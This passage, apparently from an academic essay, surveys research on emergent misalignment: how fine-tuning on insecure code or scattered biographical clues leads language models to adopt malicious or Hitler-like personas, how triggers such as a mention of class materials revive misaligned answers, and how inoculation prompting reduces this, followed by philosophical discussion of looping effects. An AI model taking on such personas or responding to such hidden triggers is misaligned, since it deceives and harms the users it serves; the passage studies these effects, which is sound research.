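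In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such characters. In four open models, harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering single features could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Stories about fictional villains may therefore affect how a chatbot behaves after training that never mentions villains.

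### Other explanations for the spread

Li and colleagues reject the idea that harmful training gives a model a generally evil persona. They measured how far each test question was from the training data in the original model's activations. The further away a question was, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. When they instead prompted models to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08.

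The correlations behind that second average vary widely. Under the evil prompt, the correlation was +0.69 for a Gemma model and −0.66 for an Olmo model, which had almost the same correlation (−0.65) after harmful training. In any case, the result is evidence only against a character that is equally evil in every task. A network could learn that the Assistant is malicious when giving advice and much less so when translating.

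A model trained on insecure code could also be getting worse at portraying characters in general. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o gave answers at either end of the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. Costa and Vicente think this loss of nuance happens alongside a shift towards darker characters.

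*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as erosion of earlier safety training. Erosion alone does not explain why the effect depends on whether the user asked for the insecure code, because the model learns to write the same code either way.

Researchers have turned this contrast into a technique called inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the prompts in harmful training data and left it out when they tested the model. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment, while a similar prompt that did not mention any bad behaviour had no such effect. Calling the model evil during training therefore made it less evil afterwards. (Anthropic has used inoculation in training some Claude models, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), though it gives only partial protection against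 cheating in reinforcement learning.)

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt explains away the apparent malice, which fits the view that the network infers a character. They also offer a simpler mechanism, in which a prompt that already makes the bad behaviour likely leaves less pressure in training to change the model's behaviour everywhere. This second explanation also covers cases with no malice to explain away. For example, after training on answers in capitalised Spanish with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", a model often wrote capitalised English when the prompt was removed.

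Some of the benefit may not depend on the prompt's meaning. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that a model trained with any fixed sentence in its prompt may learn to show a trait only when that sentence is present. This cannot explain all of the benefit, because *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* finds that prompts describing the bad trait work better than placebo prompts. Strong prompts of this kind cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less.

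The trait may also return when a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The trained model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt included a statement that the user was preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect.

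The researchers also trained models on 90 individually harmless answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When asked their name in the format used in training, the models said they were Hitler 31% of the time. This is striking evidence that networks infer a character from scattered clues. Adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training mostly stopped the models from saying they were Hitler. But models trained with that prompt often took on the Hitler persona again when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". That instruction should have discouraged the persona, so the networks must have been responding partly to its wording rather than its meaning.

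A representation of the speaker's character probably helps cause emergent misalignment in some models. It is less clear that the network forms this representation by weighing evidence about who would say such things.

### Whether the agency was there beforehand

If a rumour spreads that a shop is running out of flour, customers may rush to buy some, and the shop may run out. The rumour helped cause the shortage, but the shortage doesn't show that the shop was low on flour when the rumour started.

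An attribution of agency can also create the disposition it describes. "Pangolin answers in German" described nothing in GPT-3 before the researchers trained it on that claim. Afterwards, the model answered in German when it played Pangolin, because of some state of the network. If documents could give a model a goal in this way, the goal would be a derived cause of its later replies, but it would not have caused anything the model said before it was trained on them.

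Other attributions affect replies without becoming true. The participant who thought Day had learned to keep things light was wrong throughout, but anything they wrote because of that belief still went into Day's prompt. Those who thought Day had an agenda were right, but the evidence for this is the list of goals in its prompt, not the effect of their suspicion on how they wrote.

So we need different experiments to test an attribution's effects and its truth. Suppose a user types "I know you want to please me" and the next reply is full of compliments. Rerunning the conversation without her sentence would show how much the sentence contributed. Researchers would have to study the chatbot without that sentence to find out whether it already wanted to please her. Tests that supply the goal, which Timaite and Castelle criticised, cannot show whether the chatbot already had it.

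### Looping effects in people and in models

The philosopher Ian Hacking described something similar in human beings, which he called a looping effect. People, unlike quarks, may change in response to how experts classify them, and the experts may then have to revise the classification. One of his main examples was multiple personality. As the diagnosis spread in the late twentieth century, patients learned from therapists, books and television what the condition was supposed to be like, and their symptoms changed.

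Unlike quarks, language models can behave differently because of how people describe them. For a full loop, people would also have to notice the new behaviour and describe it differently, and developers would have to train later models on the new descriptions. This probably happens, because people constantly write about chatbots on the web and developers train models on web text. But Tice and colleagues tested only the step from descriptions to behaviour, using invented documents.

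In humans, the loop usually depends on people understanding what others say about them. A patient may accept a diagnosis, resent it or try to live up to it. Training on a document changes a network's weights whether or not the network understands that the document is about it. Tice and colleagues do not invoke defiance to explain why the model trained on text about bad AI behaved better than the ordinary model after post-training, although the result may resemble a person defying a label.

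Hacking could also assume that the people in his examples were agents before anyone classified them. Whether language models are agents is the point in dispute, and finding them in a loop does not settle it, because things that are not agents can be part of one too. A currency is not an agent, but a description of it can change its value. If a respected bank forecasts that the currency will fall, traders may sell it and make it fall, and the bank may then revise its forecast.
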